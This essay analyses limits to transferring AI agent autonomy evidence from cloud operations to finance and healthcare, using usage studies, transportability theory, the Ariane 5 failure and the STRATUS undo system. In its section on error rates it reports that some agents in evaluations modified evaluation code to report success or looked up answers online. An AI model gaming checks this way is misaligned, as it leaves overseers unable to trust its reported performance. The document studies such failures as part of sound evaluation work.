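# Limits to generalising AI agent autonomy results across cloud operations, finance and healthcare

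## What an autonomy result is, and where most of them come from

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, call other programs or send messages, while a plain chatbot only writes text. Agents now do much of their work without a person approving each step. Most of the evidence that this can go well comes from software development and from cloud operations, the work of keeping programs running on remote servers. In finance and healthcare, a wrong action is often harder to undo, harder to notice and more expensive. A good record in the cloud may therefore only weakly support giving an agent the same freedom over payments or prescriptions.

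### Autonomy and authority

The definition of an agent above follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The study uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. A narrower meaning works better for comparing kinds of work: an agent acts autonomously when it takes an action that no person has individually approved.

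Authority is what an agent may do without approval, and ability is what it can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be given more authority without any change in its ability. By default it only reads files, and the user has to approve each edit or command, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents. With auto-approval switched on, it takes many steps in a row without asking. Stein (2026) makes the general point in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's configuration, not its list of tools, determines its autonomy.

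An autonomy result is a finding that an agent with stated permissions acted without approval for each action and kept harm below a stated level.

| | Cloud operations | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent rolls back a deployment, putting the previous version of a program in place of a faulty new one | The agent releases a payment to a supplier | The agent renews a patient's prescription |
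| Authority | It may roll back any version less than a day old | It may pay invoices under $5,000 that match an order | It may renew certain blood-pressure drugs at an unchanged dose |
| Autonomy result | In six months of rollbacks that nobody approved one by one, customers lost under an hour of service | In six months of such payments, the company lost under $2,000 | In six months of such renewals, a clinical review traced no serious injury to a renewal |

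An autonomy result is a finding about whether an agent can act without a person approving every material action. A finding that an agent completes 95% of its test tasks doesn't qualify, because it measures ability. Nor does a clean record in which a person approved every action, because it reflects the work of both the person and the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into five tiers, T0 to T4, and autonomy results start at T3. At T2, a person still approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. At T4, nobody approves actions at the time, and software blocks any that fall outside the agent's limits. Hsu and colleagues call the tier, together with the domain, the permitted actions and the controls, an agent's operating boundary. Autonomy claims also vary in how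 strongly they have been tested, from a bare concept, graded E0, to a controlled comparison of outcomes in production, graded E4.

### A domain is a kind of work

A domain is a kind of operational work with its own actions, feedback and consequences. It is easy to confuse with the industry of the firm that does the work.

Stripe processes payments for other businesses, so by industry it belongs to finance. Its code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year. Stripe also runs coding agents called minions. An engineer describes a task, usually in a chat message, and the agent writes the code, runs automated tests and prepares a pull request, which is a proposed change to the company's code. According to Stripe's two-part engineering post, *Minions*, nobody intervenes during these steps. If the result looks good, the engineer asks a colleague to review it. More than 1,300 pull requests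 containing no human-written code pass human review and enter the codebase each week, a figure that InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) repeated in March.

Hsu and colleagues cite these pull requests as an example of agents already at work in financial institutions, alongside agents that draft credit assessments at the bank DBS. That is correct as a description of the industry, but the minions do software work. A minion's final output is a proposal for a human reviewer, and the minion has no access to real user data or to the live services that handle payments.

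The minions do have autonomy inside their own working environment. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* describes "devboxes", standard, easily replaced machines that Stripe keeps separate from its production systems. The agents run there with full permissions and no confirmation prompts, because a mistake can damage only the one machine. This is a sensible containment argument for writing code in an isolated environment. The 1,300 figure is a count of output with no stated level of harm, so on its own it isn't an autonomy result, even for software.

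An autonomy result belongs to the domain of the task, whichever organisation runs the agent. If a hospital's agent restarts a crashed booking server, the result is about cloud operations, and if a software company's agent pays the company's invoices, the result is about finance.

Statistics on who uses agents can obscure what work the agents do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and records the user's occupation separately from the kind of work. If a lawyer has the agent write a script to find missing clauses in contracts, the session counts under legal occupations even if it is mostly software work. Growth in the number of lawyers using the tool would therefore be poor evidence that agents are doing legal work.

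### Where agents act

Anthropic's February study is the most detailed public count of what agents do. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other firms build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent. Claude itself then read each call in context and classified it. The main results:

- Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. No other field, finance included, had more than a few percentage points.
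- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

Each of these findings needs the word "appeared" because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. They relied on Claude's classifications and validated them against internal data where they could. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Human involvement could also be missed, because a customer may review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it. The classification doesn't separate live actions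 from tests, so Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades in the sample took place.

Claude also scored calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and some of the scores look odd. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading got an average risk score of 2.2, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications got 3.6. Perhaps Claude assumed many of the trades were simulated. Anthropic asks readers to treat the scores as rough comparisons, which seems right.

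Counting by tool call also favours software, because a coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times in one job. Counting deployments gives a different result. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which, among the 69 who answered the relevant question, 48% deployed agents for technology tasks and 44% for finance and banking. So finance may have many agents that each do rather little. The same survey found that 68% of deployers typically let their agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Agents supervised this closely generate few autonomy results.

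Anthropic's other source was Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

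The authors warn against applying these findings to other fields. Many of their strongest findings rest on Claude Code, they write, and "may not generalize to other domains or products." They explain that people can test software, compare versions and review it before release. In fields where checking an agent's output takes the same expertise as producing it, the move away from step-by-step approval may be slower or take another form.

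### Why 0.8% irreversible is not a harm rate

It is tempting to read the last figure in the list as good news about safety: if 99.2% of actions are reversible, then at most 0.8% can do lasting damage. This doesn't follow. Expected harm per action is a sum over the two types of action:

harm per action = (share reversible × error rate × average loss per error) + (share irreversible × error rate × average loss per error)

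Each type of action has its own error rate and its own average loss after any recovery. Anthropic estimated the shares but not the error rates or losses, and the shares alone put no limit on the total loss. The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If every one of them was a correct email to the right customer, they did no harm. A reversible action does harm whenever it is wrong and nobody reverses it in time.

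The figure is also an average over a mix of work dominated by software. If finance made up 2% of the calls (an invented number), an overall share of 0.8% would be compatible with anywhere from none to 40% of finance actions being irreversible, with 40% being the case where every irreversible action was in finance. And because Anthropic could not link API calls into sessions, if a chain of small reversible steps together committed someone to something permanent, every step would still count as reversible.

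### Tools for finance, and few for medicine

Stein's study, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approaches the same question through the supply of tools. It covers 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Developers bundle these tools into packages called servers. Software and IT tools made up 67% of the total, and servers mainly for such work took 90% of downloads. Tools for finance and business management were 18% of the total, and their servers took 5% of downloads. (A web summary, the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 14% of tools for finance and business. In the paper 14% is the share of servers, so the summary has probably mixed up the two.)

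Finance is growing fast from a small base. Stein counted 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, and found more action tools for high-stakes financial occupations than the overall pattern would predict. Few of the tools are for healthcare, which shares a residual category with logistics, public safety and several other fields. The whole category accounts for 5% of tools and about 1% of downloads. Tools for high-stakes medical occupations tend to cover lesser subtasks such as processing images and do not cover authorising prescriptions, though private systems could differ.

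A published payment tool lets an agent make payments, but whoever configures it decides whether the agent may do so without being asked. The download figures count only installations, and Stein suggests they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

Both studies find that software dominates, but they are not fully independent because both used Claude models for classification. In Stein's validation, human experts agreed with the model on a tool's broad domain 78% of the time, and agreed only modestly with one another (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Errors of that size could change the finance figure considerably, but they are unlikely to overturn software's lead, given its 90% share of downloads.

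Neither study appears to have had a second edition by October 2026. The closest thing to one is Anthropic's June report on Claude Code sessions, which covers a single product that people overwhelmingly use for software. Anthropic found that operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) grew from 14% to 21% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, so records of work similar to cloud operations are probably accumulating faster than before.

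None of this counts autonomy results directly. It shows where agents act, and so where a record of unapproved actions can build up.

### An invented example

A hypothetical cloud agent has authority to restart services and roll back deployments. In one month it takes 1,000 actions that nobody approved beforehand, and ten of them are wrong. Engineers notice all ten within minutes and reverse them, and customers see some slow pages.

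Suppose the company's finance team wants to cite this respectable autonomy result to support an agent that releases payments, and a clinic wants to cite it for an agent that renews prescriptions. Cloud operations is the source domain, where the evidence comes from, and payments and prescription renewals are target domains, where someone wants to rely on it. Using a result from a source domain in a target domain is called transfer.

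Harm stayed low because errors were rare and all of them were caught and undone in time. The 1% error rate is based on 1,000 actions, but the 100% recovery rate is based on only ten errors, so it is less certain, even within cloud operations. If the true chance of catching and undoing an error in time were only 74%, and the errors were independent, all ten would still be caught and undone about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

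The agent also contributed little to the recovery rate, which depended on the company's monitoring, on engineers who were awake, and on the old version of the program still being there to restore. If an agent made ten wrong payments, recovery would depend on whether anyone noticed within minutes and whether the recipients gave the money back. If it renewed ten prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped, recovery would depend on who found out and how much of the effect could still be undone. The 1% error rate may not carry over either, since an agent that misjudges one deployment in a hundred might misread invoices or medical records far more often, or less often.

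## What must be true for a result to carry over

People who cite an agent's record in cloud operations usually argue in one step that it did well there, so it can work alone with payments. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent had a low error rate in the source domain.
2. Its errors will be as rare in the target domain.
3. People can undo its errors as well in the target domain as in the source domain.
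4. People will notice its errors as soon.
5. Each error costs about as much.

So the same authority is safe in the target domain.

People usually state only premise 1. The finance team in the invented example would quote the ten errors in 1,000 actions and leave the other premises unstated. Premise 2 is fairly easy to spot once someone asks. Premises 3 and 4 are easier to overlook, because the low harm in a cloud record already reflects the work of the engineers who caught and undid the errors.

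Not all of the premises are strictly necessary. Expected harm per action is the error rate multiplied by the average loss per error, and premises 3 to 5 all concern the loss. An agent that errs three times as often on payments causes no more harm per action on average if the average loss per error is a third as large. If a premise is false, the authority may still be safe, but the cloud record no longer supports it, and someone has to recalculate the expected harm with figures from the target domain. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that a clinic would accept the same level of harm as a cloud team.

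### Was the error rate low in the first place?

Premise 1 depends on someone deciding which actions were errors. Software reliability engineers call the procedure for deciding this an oracle. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates a failure from the judgement that a failure occurred, since an oracle can miss failures or flag acceptable work. In the invented cloud record, the oracle was the company's monitoring and the engineers who watched it, and they found ten errors. If they caught only half of all errors, the agent's true error rate was about 2%, and the record counts the ten they missed as successes.

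Test scores can be too high or too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agent logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent received and did, and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. Some scores were too high because agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers in online blogs, or because other agents modified the evaluation code to report success. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper's own case study, on a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, faulty and ambiguous tasks led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often frontier agents solve a task in all five of five attempts.

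A pass-or-fail score also treats all errors alike. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. Each counts as one failure, but the difference between them is most of what matters when deciding how much authority to give an agent.

Measured error rates are also subject to sampling error. Ten errors in 1,000 actions are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8% (a 95% confidence interval), assuming the actions are independent. If a single misconfigured service caused six of the ten errors, the record contains much less information than 1,000 independent trials would.

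A team with good logs and careful reviewers can deal with most of this for its own cloud work, so premise 1 will often be true. Premise 2 is harder to establish because it concerns work the agent hasn't done yet.

### External validity and transportability

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) quotes two definitions. Campbell and Stanley (1963) treat it as a question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises to. Under Manski's narrower 2007 definition, an experiment has external validity if the treated group's outcomes have the same distribution as those in an actual programme.

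Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most of the literature describes "threats", or what may go wrong, and rarely states "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result may carry over. They remark that threats are safer to cite because anyone who states an assumption invites criticism of it. Their complaint also applies to research on agents. A warning that cloud evidence "may not generalise" to medicine is true, but it gives a hospital little help in deciding whether to rely on that evidence.

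They propose a theory of transportability. An effect is transportable if, under stated assumptions about what two populations have in common, researchers can compute it for the target population from experiments in the source population and only observations of the target. Their example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the average effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by the ages of New Yorkers.

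For an agent's failures, the formula is:

P\*(y) = Σ_z P(y | z) P\*(z)

Here y is a failure and z is a type of case. P(y | z) is the agent's failure rate on that type of case in the source domain, P\*(z) is the share of target cases that are of that type, and the sum runs over all the types. The asterisk marks the target. (In the original, the first term is P(y | do(x), z), where do(x) means that the experimenter imposed the treatment x. For an agent, the treatment is letting it act without approval.)

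Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of routine cases and 5.5% of hard ones.

| | Failure rate | Share of cloud cases | Share of payment cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5% | 90% | 50% |
| Hard | 5.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The agent's overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0% in the cloud and 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3.0% for payments. The same agent makes mistakes three times as often in payments because the split there is 50/50 instead of 90/10. The finance team can estimate that split by sorting last year's invoices, before the agent pays any.

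The gap between easy and hard cases can be much wider than this. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read hazard codes from saved web pages of the European Chemicals Agency. Their weakest agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in none of its 20 runs on substances with one code and in 30 of its 70 runs on substances with two or more. They assumed a mix of 20% one-code and 80% multi-code substances, which gives this agent a failure rate of about 34%. With the mix reversed, the rate would be under 9%. They tested only nine substances, ten times each, so the percentages are rough, but the direction of the effect isn't in much doubt for this agent.

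### Two ways the formula fails

The formula assumes that P(y | z), the failure rate within a type of case, is the same in both domains. That may be false, because cases labelled "hard" in both domains may not be the same kind of case. If the agent fails on 5.5% of hard deployments but 15% of hard invoices, the 50/50 mix gives a failure rate of 7.75% instead of 3.0%.

Pearl and Bareinboim have a second version of the Los Angeles example that shows how this can happen unnoticed. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers are older than Angelenos with the same level of skill, they will respond differently, and reweighting by skill gives the wrong answer. If instead the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the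 Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting would make it wrong. The recorded data can't distinguish these situations, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

Labels for the difficulty of an agent's tasks are often stand-ins of this sort. A cloud team might sort its tickets by length, because long tickets tend to involve several services at once. Length may be a poor guide to the difficulty of invoices, since a short one with a new bank account number can be more dangerous than a long one. Tunctürk and colleagues had a related problem. They sorted substances by the number of codes in the official record, which is part of the answer the agent has to find. They note that sorting live cases would require a stand-in visible beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

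The weights can also be wrong. Once suppliers learn that an agent pays invoices under $5,000 without review, some may split larger bills, and fraudsters may submit invoices just below the limit. Last year's invoices then give the wrong P\*(z). Pearl and Bareinboim cover the general problem in a third example, where the treatment itself changes z, so the weights have to describe the target population after the treatment has begun.

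The formula also fails when the target domain has cases that the source domain never had. There is no estimate of P(y | z) for those cases, because nobody has observed the agent on them. Suppose that 10% of payment cases are of a new type and the rest divide equally between routine and hard. The routine and hard cases contribute 0.45 × 0.5% + 0.45 × 5.5% = 2.7%. The new cases contribute between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the overall rate is between 2.7% and 12.7%, and more cloud data won't narrow that range.

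To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and add a marker wherever a mechanism might differ between the two populations. Omitting a marker is an explicit assumption that the mechanism is the same in both. If every mechanism has a marker, no result carries over. A diagram comparing cloud operations with payments would need markers on the mix of cases, the documents the agent reads, and whether outsiders are trying to deceive it.

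Premise 2 can be false even without a change of domain. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for managing industrial equipment. On the planning track, mean scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test than on the public one. The teams' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.69, so the better agents mostly stayed better. On the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but 13 entries are too few for a reliable estimate. Some of the drop in planning scores may come from teams tuning their agents to the public cases, much as a company might spend a year adjusting an agent to its own cloud systems.

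### A failure rate belongs to an operational profile

Software reliability engineers arrived at the same kind of weighted sum. They define reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. The operational profile is part of those conditions: it is the mix of situations that a system meets in use, with how often each occurs. Zhao gives the textbook formula for the probability of failure on a single demand, in simplified notation:

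probability of failure = Σ_x O(x) × P_op(x)

P_op(x) is how often demand x comes up. O(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The program determines O and the user determines P_op. The failure rate depends on both, so two people can run identical software and have very different failure rates.

A study by Adams of nine large IBM products, described by Zhao, found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use, on average. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. But the 5,000-year figure depended on how IBM's customers used the products, and a customer with unusual habits might have triggered one of those faults every week.

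A count of known weaknesses is a poor guide to an agent's error rate, and so is a score on a test built to expose weaknesses. Such a test deliberately includes a higher share of hard cases than the agent would meet in use. Zhao notes that evaluators can still get a fair estimate from it by reweighting the results to match the operational profile.

They need to know the profile to do that, and with AI agents they rarely do. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed theirs and had no usage log to estimate it from. The method they build on, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), uses profiles simulated from benchmark datasets, also for lack of real operational data. A finance team with good invoice records may be better placed than these researchers to estimate its profile.

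### Ariane 5: good software on a new trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds into its launch sequence. The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

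Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if a countdown was halted at the last moment, the crew could restart it without a 45-minute realignment. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

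While it ran, the alignment function calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow and protected four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left the other three, including the horizontal-velocity variable, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

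The number stayed within the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number overflowed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

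Here premise 1 was true and premise 2 was false. The software was certain to fail on flights with a high horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 4 never flew that way, so P(z) for this type of case was zero and the fault contributed nothing to its failure rate. On Ariane 5, P\*(z) was close to one. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have improved its record without revealing the fault.

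The rocket's builders knew its new trajectory, but the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure, and that treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation had carried a "definite risk". It recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive.

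Someone moving an agent from cloud operations to payments could make a similar list of assumptions. One might be that the text the agent reads comes from the company's own machines, which is mostly true of server logs and false of invoices. This list would be harder to complete than the rocket's, because anyone could find the 16-bit limit by reading the Ariane code, but no one can find the limits of a language model's competence that way. The rocket's backup also failed, and a company that has a second copy of the same model check the first should likewise expect the two to share some mistakes.

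### The extrapolator's circle

The Ariane engineers already knew the one fact about the target that mattered, but people often turn to evidence from elsewhere because they know little about the target. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses the resulting puzzle, called the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Extrapolating safely requires knowing that the target resembles the source in the ways that affect the result, but to know that, one must already know a lot about the target, perhaps including the result itself. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, presents this as a dilemma in which the extrapolation is unjustified without the right tests in the target, but those tests would make the source unnecessary.

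The obvious way for a finance team to learn whether an AI agent errs as rarely on invoices as on deployments is to measure its errors on invoices. Once the team has done that, it no longer needs the deployment results.

Reweighting doesn't avoid the circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that populations can differ in how common a factor is, how strongly it acts, or whether it acts at all. Reweighting corrects only for how common it is. In one of his examples, extra tuition helps pupils at one school, but at another it exposes them to ridicule and lowers their test results. Knowing how many pupils get tuition at the second school doesn't help researchers who wrongly assume that it works as it did at the first. To check that assumption, they would have to study tuition at the second school, so the circle remains.

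Steel replies that partial knowledge can be enough if one compares mechanisms, a method he calls comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them were infected with hepatitis B, which also causes it, and nobody could ethically run the experiment on humans. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans don't. The rat is therefore a better guide than the mouse to aflatoxin's effect on humans.

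Researchers using this method don't need to trace the whole process in the target. They look at the stages where a difference is most likely, and preferably at a late stage through which every effect must pass. If the late stage looks the same in both, then any earlier differences evidently didn't matter. (Khosrowi mentions that another philosopher, Reiss, doubts whether the aflatoxin research really escaped the circle.)

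Khosrowi's own objection is more relevant to agents. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer, so the task was to explain something that had happened. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has yet tried in the target. His example is a scheme that hands out free bed nets against malaria. It works in one region, but people in another may use the nets for fishing. If no one there has ever received a net, existing data on the region can't show whether they would. Predicting the effect of giving an agent authority over payments for the first time poses the same problem.

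### How far the reply helps with agents

It helps more with agents than with bed nets, because an agent's work can be logged step by step. An agent typically reads a case, looks things up, settles on an action and then makes a tool call. The tool call is a natural late stage to compare, since a misreading costs the company money only if it leads to a wrong payment. Logs also record the steps that led to the call. If the agent's cloud errors came mainly from trusting out-of-date records, the finance team can find out how many of its supplier records are out of date and whether the agent checks them before it pays. The best use of a cloud record therefore seems to be as a list of suspected ways to fail that someone can look for in the new domain.

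The team can also run the agent on real invoices with the payment tool disconnected, then compare its proposed payments with what the staff paid. Toxicologists can't run an equivalent test on humans. The trial also supplies some of the observations missing in the bed-net case, because the agent goes through most of the process without having been given authority. But it brings the team back to the circle, because after a few thousand comparisons the team has an error rate for payments, and the cloud record adds little to premise 2. The error rate is useful to the finance team, but getting it requires the testing that the cloud record was hoped to make unnecessary.

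If the team skips the trial and only compares mechanisms, Steel's method can support a claim that a cause operates in the target, but premise 2 is about a rate. Learning that out-of-date records mislead the agent in both domains doesn't settle whether it will get 1% or 3% of payments wrong. The comparison can also become outdated. As Zhao notes, rewording a task without changing its meaning can alter a model's behaviour, and a change to the service can make earlier evidence less relevant.

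Examining a model's internals cannot yet settle whether it uses the same process to judge an invoice as to judge a deployment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal components that produce a model's behaviour. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a mechanism found in one model will also exist in another. He studied existing small models in four sizes, with nine versions of each size that differed only in the randomness of their training, and looked at components that attend to the previous word or word fragment. These components appeared at similar stages of training, but their positions varied more. The similarity is encouraging, but it concerns one very simple mechanism across different models. Comparing the processes that a single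 model uses for different tasks is much harder.

Log comparison still misses cases that never occurred in the cloud, because the logs contain no trace of them. Khosrowi's suggestion for policy research, to ask people with local knowledge, is useful here. Villagers can often say whether they would fish with the nets. Accounts clerks can say which invoices they have misjudged, and a hospital pharmacist can describe the renewal requests that look routine but aren't. Such answers won't produce an error rate, and people can be wrong about their own work, but the answers can reveal a missing type of case before the agent encounters it.

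The trial with the payment tool disconnected is also limited because the agent's proposals never take effect. The agent never has to work with the consequences of its earlier mistakes, and suppliers have no reason to change how they send their bills. Since no money leaves the account, the team learns how often the agent would have paid the wrong person, but not whether it could have got the money back.

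## Reversibility: what can be undone, by whom and for how long

A finance team that relies on the invented cloud record assumes that it could undo ten wrong payments as well as the engineers undid the agent's ten errors (premise 3).

### Restoration, compensation and no remedy

People call an action reversible if its effects can be either exactly restored or compensated for. Exact restoration returns a system to its state before the action, as when an engineer reinstalls the previous version of a program. Compensation offsets the action without restoring the earlier state. For example, if a shop charges a customer twice, refunding one charge corrects the balance. But if the double charge emptied the account for a week, the customer may have missed a rent payment, and the refund doesn't change that. Some actions have no remedy, such as giving a patient a tablet that they then swallow.

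To estimate the harm from errors, a team also needs to know who can undo them, how long they have to do it, what it costs and which effects on other people remain afterwards. The entries below are rough because rules vary between banks, countries and pharmacies.

| Action | Kind of undo | Who can do it | Until when | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a faulty program | Restoration | The company's engineers | While they keep the old version | Failed requests, and bad data that the program wrote |
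| Deleting a database with its backups | Restoration, if a copy survives somewhere | Perhaps the hosting provider | Until the provider overwrites the storage | The outage |
| Ordering a payment, before settlement | Cancellation, which is close to restoration | The company or its bank | Until settlement, when the money finally changes hands | Usually little |
| The same payment, after settlement | Compensation | The recipient | While the recipient has the money and is willing to return it | Fees, delays, disputes |
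| Booking the wrong clinic appointment | Rebooking, which restores or compensates depending on which slots are free | Clinic staff | Until the appointment | A longer wait, or a slot that another patient wanted |
| Dispensing the wrong drug | Restoration before the first dose, none for a dose already taken | The patient and the pharmacist | Until the first dose | Any effects on the patient's health |

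The time limit is easy to overlook. If a company can cancel payments only until 6 p.m. and its staff notice 30% of the wrong ones by then, they can cancel at most that 30%, however good the cancellation software is.

### How STRATUS undoes its own mistakes

Cloud engineers can automate part of the recovery as well. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of the same name that repairs cloud failures without human intervention. It has four agents. A detection agent looks for failures, a diagnosis agent works out their location and cause, a mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it makes things worse. Only the mitigation and undo agents can change the cloud system. An ordinary program, not a language model, decides when each agent runs.

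A repair goes as follows.

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity, a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines. A total crash has infinite severity.
2. The mitigation agent runs a sequence of at most 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state. The mitigation agent can then try another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

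To restore the state, the undo agent works through a stack of past commands, reversing the newest first. Each entry records a command and the earlier state of whatever it changed. Chen and colleagues describe this part as mechanical and "arguably not intelligent". Making sure that every command has an undo is harder. STRATUS blocks commands that don't have one, or replaces them with commands that do. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

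The resulting guarantee, called Transactional No-Regression, is that the severity after each repair attempt is no higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. The proof is a short induction. Reading data changes nothing, a repair that stays in place can't have raised the severity, and a repair that raised it is undone. In one of the paper's examples, a failure starts with a severity of 15, the agent installs a faulty software image that raises it to 24 and then 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

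The guarantee covers only the states between repair attempts. While the severity was 30, the other agents in STRATUS couldn't see that state, but customers could still have been using the service. This hardly matters when a web page loads slowly for a few minutes. But if one of the 20 commands had released a payment, the money might have left before STRATUS measured anything. The measurement might also have missed the mistake, because a payment to the wrong supplier sets off no alert and makes no machine unhealthy, so the severity would not change and the payment would stand.

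### What the benchmarks showed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into emulated cloud systems. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 problems on AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the best rival agent. On ITBench it fixed 9 of 18 (50.0%), compared with 9.2%.

The ITBench result is weaker than it looks. In eight problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting failed components one by one. This worked because the program injecting the faults didn't recognise restarted components, so the faults went away. The authors acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration or broken hardware.

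The more interesting result for premise 3 comes from a test on AIOpsLab that removed parts of STRATUS to see what each contributed. With a single attempt per problem, STRATUS fixed 2 of the 13 problems. When it could retry but not undo, it fixed 3, since each new attempt started from whatever state the last one had left. When it could both retry and undo, it fixed 9. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but going from 3 to 9 is a large difference. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one would presumably get more repairs right the first time. That would change the success rates but not the guarantee, which rests on three assumptions about the system around the model.

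### The same assumptions outside the cloud

The first assumption is exclusive write access, meaning only one agent can change the system at a time. The second is faithful undo, meaning the undo agent restores the earlier state exactly. The third is a bounded risk window, which limits the number of commands in one attempt.

| | Released payment | Executed trade | Dispensed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
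| Exclusive write access | False: the company can lock its own ledger, but the recipient can spend the money | False: other people's trades keep moving the price | False: the patient and other doctors go on making decisions |
| Faithful undo | False after settlement: a refund is a new payment that someone else has to make | False: the agent can sell what it bought, but at a new price | False once the patient takes a dose |
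| Bounded risk window | True, but one command can send any amount | True, but one order can be for any number of shares | True, but one renewal can supply months of tablets |

Bounded risk is the easiest of the three to satisfy and does the least to limit losses, because it limits the number of commands. A finance team would have to limit the amount of money instead, as the $5,000 cap on the hypothetical payments agent was meant to do.

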